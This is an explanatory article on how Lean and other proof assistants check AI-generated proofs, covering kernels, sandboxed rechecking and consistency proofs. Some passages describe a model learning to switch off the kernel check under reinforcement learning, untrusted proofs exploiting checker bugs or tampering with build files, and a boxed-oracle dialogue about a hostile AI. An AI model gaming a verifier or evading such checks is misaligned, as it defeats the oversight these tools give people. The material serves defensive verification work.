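# Formal Proof Checkers as Verifiers of AI-Generated Mathematics

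## What a proof checker does and what it certifies

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking the proofs. Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL Light are the most relevant here. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn had such a system, AUTOMATH, in 1968. By 1977 Jutting had used it to construct the complex numbers from pure logic, which nobody matched for about twenty years, according to Paulson's *Why not just use Lean?* (2026). Most mathematicians ignored these programs until the last decade. Now AI systems write proofs in their languages too. Checking is useful here because a reader can rely on a checked proof without relying on whoever, or whatever, produced it, though how far depends on what the checker does.

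### Printed proofs and formal proofs

A printed proof is an argument written for trained readers. It skips steps they can fill in, and it counts as correct once competent people have checked it and found nothing wrong. This works well for most mathematics but badly for some. As Adams recounts in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), one false proof of the four-colour theorem escaped notice for 11 years. Tom Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture (no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges) ran to about 300 pages plus tens of thousands of lines of computer code. After five exhausting years, the referees had found no error but said only that they were "99% certain" the proof was correct.

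A formal proof states every step explicitly. It starts from a fixed list of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and each step applies one of a short, fixed list of rules. A typical rule lets one conclude B from A and "A implies B". A program can check whether a step obeys the rule by comparing strings of symbols, without interpreting what they mean.

Formal proofs are long. Hales and an international team worked from 2003 to 2014 on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took about 20 person-years. Adams counts about 1.3 billion elementary inference steps in its main part alone. Instead of writing out every step, people write a script of high-level commands, and the software expands each command into elementary steps, sometimes thousands of them. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), the team's report, a proof in HOL Light is more reliable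 "by orders of magnitude" than one that has only been through peer review. The team had an interest in that conclusion, but it had also worked with both kinds of proof, and the formal work had turned up small errors in Hales's original text, none of them fatal.

### One theorem, from statement to proof term

Lean's tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* has an example so small that every stage of the process fits on the page. It concerns two arbitrary statements, p and q. If p holds and q holds, then "p and q and p" holds. In Lean:

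```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of propositions, so the first bracket introduces p and q as propositions. The next two brackets supply the hypotheses, where `hp : p` means "hp is a proof of p". The claim follows the last colon, where ∧ means "and". Lean groups the claim to the right, as p ∧ (q ∧ p). This line is the formal statement and contains no proof yet.

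The colon here declares both that p is a proposition and that hp is a proof of p. In Lean, a proposition is a type and its proofs are the objects of that type, so proving the theorem means constructing an object of type `p ∧ q ∧ p`. Someone who has not constructed one yet can write `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean accepts the file with a warning.

Users rarely write the object out directly. They give tactics, which are commands that build it piece by piece:

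```
apply And.intro
exact hp
apply And.intro
exact hq
exact hp
```

`And.intro` is the rule that a proof of a and a proof of b together make a proof of a ∧ b. The first command applies it to the claim and leaves two smaller goals, p and q ∧ p. The command `exact hp` settles the goal p by pointing to the hypothesis. A second use of `And.intro` splits q ∧ p into its halves, and the last two commands settle those from the hypotheses. Out of all this Lean assembles a proof term, an expression in a small core language, which a user can display:

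```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩
```

The term is a function that takes any two propositions and a proof of each, and returns the expression in angle brackets, which is shorthand for `And.intro hp (And.intro hq hp)`.

The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks every step and that one has to trust. It works out what the term proves, from the inside outwards. Since hq proves q and hp proves p, the inner `And.intro` proves q ∧ p. Since hp proves p, the outer one proves p ∧ (q ∧ p). The kernel then compares this result with the statement at the top. They match, so Lean records the theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by the developer ammkrn, calls this comparison "where the rubber meets the road". If a faulty tactic had produced ⟨hq, hq, hp⟩ instead, the kernel would have computed q ∧ q ∧ p, which does not match the statement, and rejected the proof.

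The kernel checks only the proof term, not the tactics that produced it. The tutorial also gives a two-line script for the same theorem, which yields the same term. A tactic can therefore be elaborate or badly written without compromising the check. Aesop, a library that automates parts of proofs in Lean, relies internally on a definition that Lean's logic forbids. As ammkrn explains, this does no harm because Aesop produces an ordinary proof term, which the kernel checks. Likewise, when a language model writes a tactic script, the kernel checks the term that the script produces.

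Serious theorems differ from `test` in two ways. First, their terms cite other theorems by name instead of proving everything afresh. Many of those theorems come from Mathlib, Lean's community library of definitions and theorems, where people review every addition. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) puts Mathlib at more than 1.6 million lines. Second, the kernel's comparison gets harder. The kernel treats two expressions as the same when it can turn one into the other by unfolding definitions and computing. It matches "n + 1" with "the successor of n" at once, but comparisons in large proofs can take a lot of computation.

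### Two ways to keep the trusted part small

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), de Bruijn's answer was that proofs should be checkable by a program short enough for a person to check by hand. Lean and Rocq follow this principle, now called the de Bruijn criterion. They build the whole proof term before checking it, and because the term still exists afterwards, anyone can export it and run a different checker on it. Paulson (2022) points out in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that the author of that checker can be somebody who "absolutely distrusts the supplied proof".

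Stored proofs take up memory, though, which was scarce in 1972. Robin Milner's first proof assistant, LCF, ran on a Stanford computer that served dozens of researchers and could address little more than a megabyte, and the proofs kept filling it. In the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept the theorems but discarded the proofs, so that earlier steps made room for later ones.

In proof checkers of the LCF family, which includes Isabelle and HOL Light, the programming language prevents users from simply declaring something a theorem. *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) describes how Milner's group wrote the LCF system in their own language, ML, and gave theorems a special data type that only the kernel's functions can produce. Each of these functions implements one rule of inference. For example, one might take the theorems A and "A implies B" and return the theorem B. Users can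 write programs of any complexity on top of the kernel, but any theorem those programs produce must have been derived by these rules.

Users of LCF systems and users of systems that store proof terms have argued for decades about whether the terms are worth keeping. Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks that Lean and Rocq keep them for no good reason. Both systems treat all proofs of a given proposition as equal, so they store what Paulson calls "giant terms that denote nothing", which take up tens of megabytes. This seems right as a point about logic. But Paulson also grants that an LCF system delivers no certificate for an outsider to check, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel. When the proof comes from a stranger or an AI system, an independent check justifies the extra storage. LCF users can also get an independent check, though with more work. The Kepler team, for example, verified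 its main statement a second time in a separate program, HOL Zero.

Kernels described as small vary widely in size. HOL Light's takes about 400 lines of code for its types, terms and rules, according to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014). Rocq's has around 20,000 lines of OCaml, plus 10,000 of C for a component that speeds up the comparison of expressions (Sozeau 2021, *Touring the MetaCoq Project*). For Lean there is only a rough figure. In a thread on Lean's discussion forum (Dvořák 2025, *Trusted codebase size*), the mathematician Floris van Doorn tentatively guessed 20,000 lines, and put the separately written checkers for Lean at 6,000 to 8,000.

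A careful reader can get through a 400-line kernel in a day or two, but few people will read 20,000 lines that closely. Lean and Rocq have larger kernels than HOL Light largely because their logics have much more built in. Lean partly compensates by having several independent checkers, so a false theorem would have to get past all of them.

### Finding and checking

A kernel checks a proof term by applying the rule for each piece, without making any choices. Searching for a proof consists almost entirely of choices, and the search may never end. Kepler posed his conjecture in 1611, and Hales proved it in 1998. According to Adams, the main text of the formal proof replays in about 5 hours, and the thousands of inequalities the proof also needs take around 5,000 hours more, spread over some 600 parallel sessions. Checking can therefore take a lot of computer time, but it requires no ingenuity.

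A checker's verdict depends only on the proof, so Hales could accept proofs from anyone without judging the contributors. The main text broke down into about 700 lemmas, and he offered a cash bounty for each. A script was acceptable if it proved the lemma agreed on beforehand, under the right name, and added no new axioms. Around ten people had work accepted.

Ordinary mathematics has no such arrangement. Nobody can personally verify every result they build on, so mathematicians lean on authors they know and journals they trust, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes as a "trust bottleneck". A checked proof from an unknown author is as good as one from a famous author. It is as good when it comes from a machine, and also when the author would have liked to cheat, as long as the checking takes place where the author cannot interfere with it. (Lean has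 separate tools for proofs from sources like that.)

Proof checkers particularly interest people who worry about AI systems more capable than their overseers. Supervision normally depends on someone who can judge the work, and it breaks down when the work is too hard for that person to judge. A proof checker lets people confirm an answer they could neither have found nor followed. Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem. Most of us could not audit its proof, but its statement is short. A person has to check only that the Lean version of the statement expresses the theorem, and the kernel checks the proof.

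Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, includes a dialogue in which Alice wants to build a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, because that sounds safe. Bob keeps finding ways a hostile AI could do harm through its answers, so Alice keeps tightening the design, adding a sealed chamber on the Moon, layers of simulation, and a limit of a few bits per answer. In the final version, the AI produces proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. A verifier checks the proofs and outputs 0 or 1, and then thermite destroys the apparatus, so no person ever reads anything the AI wrote. An output of 1 means that the theorem has a proof, but 0 means very little, since the AI may have failed to find a proof or withheld one.

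Bob agrees that this "might actually work", but adds that it is now useless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety group where Yudkowsky works, almost never had a known theorem waiting for a proof. Bob estimates that such a box would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead and the institute's own field "maybe a week or a month", because most of the work there was thinking up the theorems. Alice suggests that the AI could propose theorems as well, but that would again give it a rich channel to its readers, which brings back Bob's original worries.

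Bob's complaint applies most to research where nobody yet knows what to prove, but elsewhere people often do know. Paulson reports that Amazon Web Services announced in December 2025 a component for isolating its customers' virtual machines, backed by 260,000 lines of Isabelle that include proofs of confidentiality and integrity. Engineers can name properties like these before any proof exists, but they may still formalise them incorrectly. Paulson, who has worked on security protocols, complains that researchers in that area have often formalised their models in a dubious way that favours the result they wanted. Miranda is far more hopeful and thinks that most of what we care about, including love, could take mathematical form, though he calls this a "hot take". The experience with security protocols seems the better guide, and it suggests that a checker can help with oversight only as far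 as people can write down what they want.

### What acceptance means

Lean's reference manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. Lean can settle only whether the proof is valid. People must judge whether the statement is faithful, meaning that it matches the intended theorem, and whether the theorem was worth proving. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation article that Lean will certify even that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

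A proof's validity also depends on its axioms, and Lean can list the ones a theorem uses. The list for `test` is empty. Ordinary Lean mathematics relies on three axioms. One makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, another lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal when sorting them into classes, and the third lets them pick an element from any type that has one. The list also includes any `sorry`, because Lean turns it into an axiom. The editor puts its check marks beside a theorem even when a lemma it indirectly depends on still ends in `sorry`, and only the list of axioms shows the gap. Users can also declare their own axioms, and a theorem that uses one is only as trustworthy as that axiom.

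When a proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement, read with the definitions it uses, follows from the given axioms, provided the checker works. Its code, the logic it implements and the computer it runs on must all be sound. The Lean release notes for August 2026 include fixes for several soundness bugs in the kernel, which are flaws that let a checker accept a proof of something false.

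## How a Lean proof from an untrusted source is checked

How much checking a Lean proof needs depends on where it came from. Lean's reference manual calls a proof attempt honest when its author is trying to produce a valid proof. An honest attempt may contain mistakes or use tactics with bugs, but it does not include code written only to get around the checks. Malicious code is written to trick the reader, exploit a bug or take over the computer it runs on. The manual puts "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" in the malicious class.

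The label "untrusted" is a precaution. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on proof checkers at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, writes that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Others worry about how the models learn. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model whenever a program accepts its proof, so training can also reward any trick that fools the program. In *FRO's new verifier* (2025), a thread on Lean's discussion forum, Jason Rute imagines a model whose proofs get past the tactics but fail in the kernel, and which learns to switch the kernel check off. He adds that this might happen too rarely for anyone to notice. Someone who receives a million lines of machine-written Lean cannot find such a trick by reading them, and the extra checks mostly take computer time, so the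 precaution seems right.

### From check marks to replay

The manual describes four checks, each stricter than the one before. The simplest is to look for the two blue check marks that the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted a proof of it. They rule out an unfinished proof, a `sorry` in the proof itself, a faulty tactic, and a proof that Lean is still checking in the background. They do not reveal a `sorry` in a lemma that the proof uses, or an added axiom. The marks are enough for a mathematician who is building on Mathlib and knows what is in the file.

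The list of axioms printed by the command `#print axioms` shows both, and also shows when a proof depends on native evaluation. Large calculations can be slow in the kernel, so Lean can instead compile a calculation, run it as an ordinary program and adopt the answer as an axiom. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and external checkers cannot confirm the answer because they have no access to the compiler. Since Lean 4.29, the tactics that work this way have added a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reader can count the answers that the kernel has not checked.

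Both checks rely on Lean's own records, which a Lean file can tamper with. Tactics are programs that run while Lean builds a file, and the file can define new ones. Such a program can use Lean's internal functions to add a theorem to the records without sending it to the kernel. A tool called lean4checker guards against this. It reads the compiled files where Lean saves a project's definitions and proofs, and sends their contents through the kernel again, including any theorem that skipped it the first time. It also catches accidental errors in Lean's bookkeeping, which can arise when Lean processes several proofs in parallel.

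A determined attacker can still defeat this check in two ways. lean4checker assumes that the compiled files are well formed, but an attacker can craft one that is not. Hostile code can also compromise the computer during the build, after which no check on that computer can be trusted. The developers recommend the tool as protection against bugs and as "a deterrent against simple attacks".

Lean 4.35 added a command, `lake check`, that makes both attacks much harder. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the command exports a project and rechecks it inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. With the option `--paranoid`, the command also runs four additional kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory is corrupted, whereas the ordinary version might return a wrong answer. But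 `lake check` confirms only that the theorems in a project have valid proofs, not that they include the theorem the recipient wanted.

### Comparator

Comparator, the manual's strictest check, starts from the theorem the recipient wanted. The recipient, or someone the recipient trusts, writes a short file called the challenge. It states the theorem and has `sorry` where the proof would go. For the small theorem `test` from the previous section, the challenge is one line:

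```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := sorry
```

The submitter supplies another file, the solution, with the same statement and a real proof:

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩
```

In a serious case, the solution may import thousands of further files. The recipient also writes a settings file that names the theorems to compare and the axioms the solution may use, normally the three standard ones. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, comparator then goes through six steps:

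1. It builds the challenge and exports it, which means writing out the definitions, theorems and proof terms as plain data.
2. It builds the solution in a sandbox, where the solution's code can read the disk but can write almost nowhere outside the project's build folder.
3. It exports the solution, again in a sandbox.
4. It compares the two exports. The statement must be the same in both, and so must every definition that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions.
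5. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It sends the exported solution through the kernel.

Henrik Böving, who wrote comparator at the Lean FRO, explains in Rute's thread that it is designed for a user who trusts the challenge completely and treats the solution as "arbitrarily evil". Böving put the last three steps at 176 lines of code, which someone could read carefully in an afternoon. Nearly all the other work goes into isolating those lines from hostile code.

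The comparison in step 4 is literal. The kernel treats "n + 1" and "the successor of n" as the same, but comparator rejects a solution whose statement uses one where the challenge uses the other. The difference has little mathematical significance, and an honest submitter can usually fix the mismatch by restating the theorem in the challenge's form.

### Why comparator checks an export

Building a Lean file runs the code inside it. If that code shared a process with the checker, it might make the checker report success even if the proof were invalid. Without a sandbox, the code could also rewrite the challenge, so that comparator would check for a different theorem from the one the recipient intended. Comparator's documentation therefore warns users not to compile a solution before giving it to comparator.

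Even a compiled file is risky to open, because Lean loads it straight into memory and follows the addresses in it without checking them. A corrupted file can therefore take control of the program that reads it. Comparator reads compiled files through a separate exporting program, which runs in a sandbox and can only pass data on.

An attacker who takes over the exporter can send comparator any data, but comparator still compares the statement in the data with the challenge and runs the proof through the kernel. If the data passes both checks, it contains a valid proof of the right theorem, regardless of where it came from. For the same reason, it is safe to use a badly written tactic.

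Since the export is plain data, users can also give it to other checkers. According to an earlier edition of Lean's manual, comparator ran only the official kernel, and users had to assume, among other things, that this kernel was correct. The current command, `lake comparator --paranoid`, runs several separately written kernels, so the only thing users have to assume about the kernels is that no single bug affects all of them. Users still rely on Lean's logic, comparator's own code, the sandbox and the challenge file.

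Comparator is slow by the standards of AI training. In October 2025 Böving timed it at 20 seconds for a recent proof on one processor core. That wait is acceptable for a final verdict, and Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization accepts any correct solution that passes comparator. During training, however, the graphics processors sit idle while a checker works through each batch of proofs, and Böving guessed that a useful answer would have to come within about a second. Several people in the thread asked for a fast mode that does not recheck Mathlib. Böving resisted because a claim that a proof had passed the official tool could then be ambiguous. Rute agreed that the slow version should judge anything important, but warned that without a fast check as well, developers would unknowingly train their models to exploit weaknesses in Lean. Both concerns can be met if the fast tool has a different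 name, as another participant, Niels Voss, requested.

### Statements that look right on the screen

Comparator compares exported statements because the text of a file can be misleading. Any Lean file can define new notation or change what existing notation means. A solution could make ∧ mean "or". Its statement of `test` would then match the challenge character for character but claim only that p or q or p holds. The exports contain no such notation. The challenge's export refers to Lean's definition of "and" and the solution's export to its definition of "or", so comparator rejects the solution.

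A similar problem arises when a proof assistant displays a theorem that it has already checked. *Pollack-inconsistency* (Wiedijk, 2012) names the problem after Robert Pollack, a computer scientist who had written about when people should believe a machine-checked proof. Roughly, a proof assistant is Pollack-inconsistent if it can print a formula that it would not read back as the same formula, for example because two different symbols look identical on the screen. Even if the kernel is flawless and every theorem it accepts is true, a person looking at the screen can then believe that it has proved something else, possibly something false.

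Wiedijk gave examples from several proof assistants of the time and argued that a small change to the printing code would fix the problem. Mark Adams's *HOL Zero's Solutions for Pollack-Inconsistency* (2016) addresses it in HOL Zero, the program in which the Kepler team rechecked its main statement. A general fix is harder in Lean because users can define their own notation. The best protection for a reader is to view the theorem in a file that the submitter could not change. If a challenge file imports only Mathlib, Mathlib's reviewers have approved all the notation in it, and the submitter has no influence over how the theorem is displayed.

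Some statements need definitions that Mathlib lacks. In doubtful cases, the manual advises examining every definition the statement refers to, especially custom notation and type classes, which Lean uses to decide what a symbol like + means for a given kind of object. Some external checkers can also print a statement in a raw form that ignores the notation in the source file.

### Buzzard's four questions

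In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. A month later the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his Xena Project blog. He sets out four questions that people should ask about a collection of Lean code, particularly an AI-generated one, before they call its theorems correct. In his words:

1. "Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?"
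2. "does the code compile?"
3. "does the code prove the theorem as stated?"
4. "does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?"

Comparator cannot check whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, because it only compares formal statements with each other. Someone who can read both has to do that. Buzzard gives the example of a two-line Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the definition, because a statement can be well-formed and false. Anyone who tried to prove this statement would soon find the mistake. A mistake that made the statement weaker than intended would be more dangerous, because it would make the proof easier.

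Most people who know Lean and some mathematics would spot the missing condition at once. Other statements take much longer to read. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, which a reader would have to go through to be sure what the statement meant.

Challenge files are also hard to get right. Rute expected that "a large number of times the challenge will have mistakes in it", and that many proofs would come with no challenge. The recipient might then want a program to extract the statement from the submitted files, but Böving called this an easy trap, because comparator assumes that the challenge is trustworthy. Rute suggested a safer method for theorems that are easy to state, in which the recipient writes the statement without looking at the submission and then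 uses the submitted proof to prove it.

A computer can check whether the code compiles, but it may need a lot of memory. After Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the company asked Buzzard to look at them. He put the code in a sandbox on his own computer and soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, which he did on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A build can also succeed without Lean checking the main theorem, if it leaves out the file that contains the theorem. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's short guide for people who claim to have proved something in Lean, includes the question of whether the build covers that file.

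Comparator checks whether the code proves the theorem as stated. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it this way, within about a day, on a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. But this check is sufficient only when the challenge fixes everything except the proof. Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, often because the task is to find out whether a conjecture is true. In an example from comparator's documentation, the challenge asks the solver to supply a proposition S and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when S does. S is meant to be either "true" or "false", but a solver can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof is then trivial and comparator accepts it, although the solver has contributed nothing. The documentation therefore requires a further check of every such solution,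 possibly by a person.

Machines can check for bugs in the official kernel fairly well by running other kernels on the same export. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities on the Lean community blog, sets a broader requirement in the last of its four criteria, that "the lean proof is valid". This also covers a flaw in Lean's logic itself, which every kernel that implements the logic correctly would share.

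According to Breitner, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers, now has 36 of them. Running a second checker has already mattered in practice. A kernel bug found in July 2026 survived export, so it also affected comparator unless users ran external checkers too, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026). Agreement between programs is only evidence that they are right, because people can make the same mistake independently or copy it from each other's code. Two of the kernels that now ship with Lean, con-leche and con-ron, come with machine-checked proofs of their own soundness.

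## Proofs that the checkers themselves are sound

A proof checker can be unsound for two reasons. Its logic may be inconsistent, so that its rules allow a proof of a contradiction and therefore of every statement. Or its program may contain a mistake and accept a step that the rules forbid. Running several kernels guards only against the second problem. Mathematicians can try to rule out both by proof. They have had such proofs for the logics for years, mostly on paper. Proofs about the programs are longer and newer, and the first Lean kernel with a finished consistency proof dates from 2026.

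### Types as sets

To show that a logic is consistent, logicians usually build a model of it. They translate everything in the logic into objects they already understand, and check that every rule is correct for those objects. For Lean, each type becomes a set, and each object of the type becomes a member of that set. The type of functions from A to B becomes the set of all functions from A's set to B's set. A proposition is also a type, and its objects are its proofs. It becomes a set with one member if it is true and the empty set if it is false. One member is enough because Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal.

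The theorem `test` derives p ∧ q ∧ p from a proof of p and a proof of q. If p and q both translate to the one-member set, so does p ∧ q ∧ p, and the proof term translates to its member. If p or q translates to the empty set, at least one hypothesis has no proof, so there is nothing to verify. A consistency proof uses an argument like this for every rule of the logic to show that whenever the rules give a term a type, the term's translation is a member of the type's translation. Lean's proposition `False` has no proof because it translates to the empty set, and a proof would have to translate to a member of that set.

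Lean's three standard axioms also hold in this model. Propositional extensionality holds because two propositions that imply each other are either both true or both false, so they translate to the same set. Quotient soundness holds because sorting objects into equivalence classes is an ordinary operation on sets. The axiom of choice, which picks an element from any non-empty type, corresponds to set theory's own axiom of choice.

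Modelling Lean in set theory requires extra axioms because Lean's types themselves have types. The type of natural numbers is an object of `Type`, `Type` is an object of `Type 1`, and so on without end. These levels, called universes, prevent the paradoxes that would follow if a type of all types contained itself. The set that models a universe must contain all the function sets, unions and similar sets formed from its members. Such sets come from inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, with the axiom of choice) cannot prove any exist. A single Lean proof mentions only finitely many universes, so the model needs ZFC plus, for each number n, an axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals.

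Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, and earlier work by Benjamin Werner together show that Lean's logic and a version of set theory are equiconsistent, meaning that if either is consistent, so is the other. Werner had translated in both directions between set theory and the kind of type theory behind Rocq. Carneiro's argument was an ordinary written proof, and as late as 2025 nobody had formalised it.

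HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL, the main version of Isabelle, need much weaker assumptions. Their logic, higher-order logic, has no hierarchy of universes, and ZFC alone is enough to construct a model. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL over a set-theoretic universe*, checked such a model in Isabelle for a standard form of this logic. The axiom of infinity made the work harder because it requires a function that sends different objects to different objects but still misses one, as n ↦ n + 1 misses 0. No finite set has such a function, so Benzmüller and Kirchner could not use finite models, which had sufficed for their earlier results, and took the natural numbers as their basic objects.

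### Why every consistency proof is relative

Carneiro's theorem states that if ZFC with these cardinals is consistent, then so is Lean's logic. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, of 1931, shows that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. Any proof that Lean's logic is consistent must therefore assume something that the logic itself cannot prove.

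Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, showed that two universes and the law of excluded middle (every proposition is true or false) are enough for Lean's logic to prove that ZF is consistent, and he formalised the proof. Logicians had expected that, without the axiom of choice or something similar, Lean's logic would be far weaker than ZF. The result removes much of the hope that a smaller assumption might suffice, even for Lean without choice.

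It follows that ZF cannot prove Lean's logic consistent, even in this reduced form. If ZF were inconsistent, a finite derivation would show it, and Lean could confirm that derivation by calculation. But Lean also proves that ZF is consistent, so Lean's logic would contradict itself. ZF can carry out this argument, so if it proved Lean's logic consistent, it would also prove itself consistent. Gödel's theorem forbids that as long as ZF is consistent.

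A relative proof is still useful because it lets confidence in Lean's rules rest on a set theory that far more people have studied. A contradiction in Lean's logic would yield one in set theory with inaccessible cardinals, and set theorists have worked with these cardinals for most of a century without finding a contradiction.

Consistency alone is a weak guarantee, however, because a consistent theory can prove false statements. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it stays consistent when we add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", which is then a false claim about whole numbers. So Lean's equiconsistency with a respectable set theory does not by itself rule out Lean proving similar falsehoods. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean and set theory with inaccessible cardinals prove the same formulas of second-order arithmetic, the language for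 statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem is such a statement, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to one. A mathematician who accepts this set theory therefore has no reason to be more suspicious of Lean's logic on such questions, though the theorem does not guarantee that a statement proved in Lean can be proved in ZFC alone.

### HOL Light and Candle

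The results so far concern rules on paper, and whether a program follows those rules has to be proved separately. HOL Light was a natural place to start because its kernel is so small. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, described its logic inside HOL Light for *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006). He defined the formulas, the rules and the meaning of each formula in terms of sets, and proved that the rules never lead from true formulas to a false one. Because of Gödel's theorem, he needed two versions. In one, he added an axiom that supplies a larger universe of sets and proved the full logic consistent. In the other, he added nothing and proved the consistency of the logic without its axiom of infinity. Harrison verified a detailed model of the kernel rather than the code as it runs, and he left out the part that handles new definitions.

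Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen and colleagues added the definitions in *HOL with Definitions* (2014). They worked in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, and produced a verified kernel in CakeML, a dialect of the programming language ML. CakeML's compiler has a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program should.

Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell then used CakeML to build a whole proof assistant, which they presented in *Candle* (2022). Candle is a close copy of HOL Light, so users' ML programs run in the same process as the kernel. A proof about only the kernel's functions would not be enough, since a user's program might still fabricate a theorem. Candle's proof also covers users' programs and the compiler, which runs inside Candle and translates whatever the user types. It shows that every theorem exported by the running machine code is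 valid in higher-order logic.

The result assumes that the processor behaves as the formal description of its instructions requires, that the code handling input and output works, and that a large enough universe of sets exists. Readers also have to trust HOL4, which checked the proof. That risk seems small, because a bug in HOL4 would matter only if the Candle proof happened to trigger it.

### MetaRocq and lean4lean

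Rocq's logic is much stronger than HOL Light's, so its developers took a different approach. *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues in the MetaRocq project (then called MetaCoq), presents a type checker for Rocq, written in Rocq, with a proof that it accepts only terms that the typing rules allow. The team assumed as an axiom that the logic is normalising, instead of building a model. Normalising means that every well-typed term finishes computing after finitely many steps.

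Normalisation implies consistency, because a fully computed proof of `False` would have to begin with a constructor of `False`, and there are none. Rocq therefore cannot prove that its own logic is normalising, so Sozeau and colleagues had to assume it. They describe the result as shifting what people must trust from the code to the theory. Their first checker omitted Rocq's module system and one form of polymorphism. They later also proved the checker complete, meaning that it accepts every term the rules allow. The official Rocq kernel is still a separate OCaml program with no such proof.

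The same approach would not work for Lean, whose logic is not normalising. No program can decide in every case whether Lean's rules make two expressions equal. Lean's kernels use an approximation that sometimes fails to recognise an equality, so they occasionally reject a valid proof, but the approximation does not make them accept false ones. The Lean Kernel Arena has 30 corner cases where a checker may either accept or reject, and the checkers there disagree on many of them.

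Carneiro's attempt to verify a Lean checker began with *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2023), a post on Lean's discussion forum that announced a direct rewrite of the official C++ kernel in Lean. A paper with the same main title (Carneiro, 2024) describes the program as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. The program can check all of Mathlib, 20% to 50% more slowly than the official kernel. Carneiro chose Lean partly because people can prove things about a Lean program in Lean.

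Proving that lean4lean is sound requires both a formal theory of Lean's rules and a proof that the program obeys them, and the theory has been hard to develop. For instance, it should include a proof that if the rules make the function types A → B and C → D equal, then they also make A equal to C and B equal to D. This is harder to prove than it looks because the rules allow chains of equalities, and a chain from one function type to another might pass through expressions that are not function types.

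In December 2026 Breitner reported rumours that AI had finished the theory, but nobody had published it yet. In October de Moura had expected the verification to be complete within a few months. He considers the verification important because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely. A proof about lean4lean would be the nearest thing to a proof about the kernel Lean users run every day. The two programs still differ in practice. In the Arena's results of late November, lean4lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs but also 7 of the 150 valid ones.

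### From a verifying checker to con-leche

In the summer of 2026, AI models were finding bugs in Lean's kernel. Rather than wait for lean4lean, Breitner explained a plan for a *verifying* checker to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on 30 July. Such a checker has no general proof of its own soundness, but it justifies every step of each check in a simpler system. People who trust the simpler system can then trust that result, even if the checker has bugs.

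Breitner's simpler system was set theory, in a small LCF-style kernel. He built this kernel into a copy of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Every Lean expression e had a translation [e] into sets, along the lines of the model above. When the checker reduced e to e′, it also had to prove [e] = [e′], and when it inferred that e had type t, it had to prove [e] ∈ [t].

Set theory also has a simpler notion of equality than Lean. In set theory, once a = b is proved, a can be replaced with b anywhere, but Lean's kernel will not swap one expression for another just because they have been proved equal.

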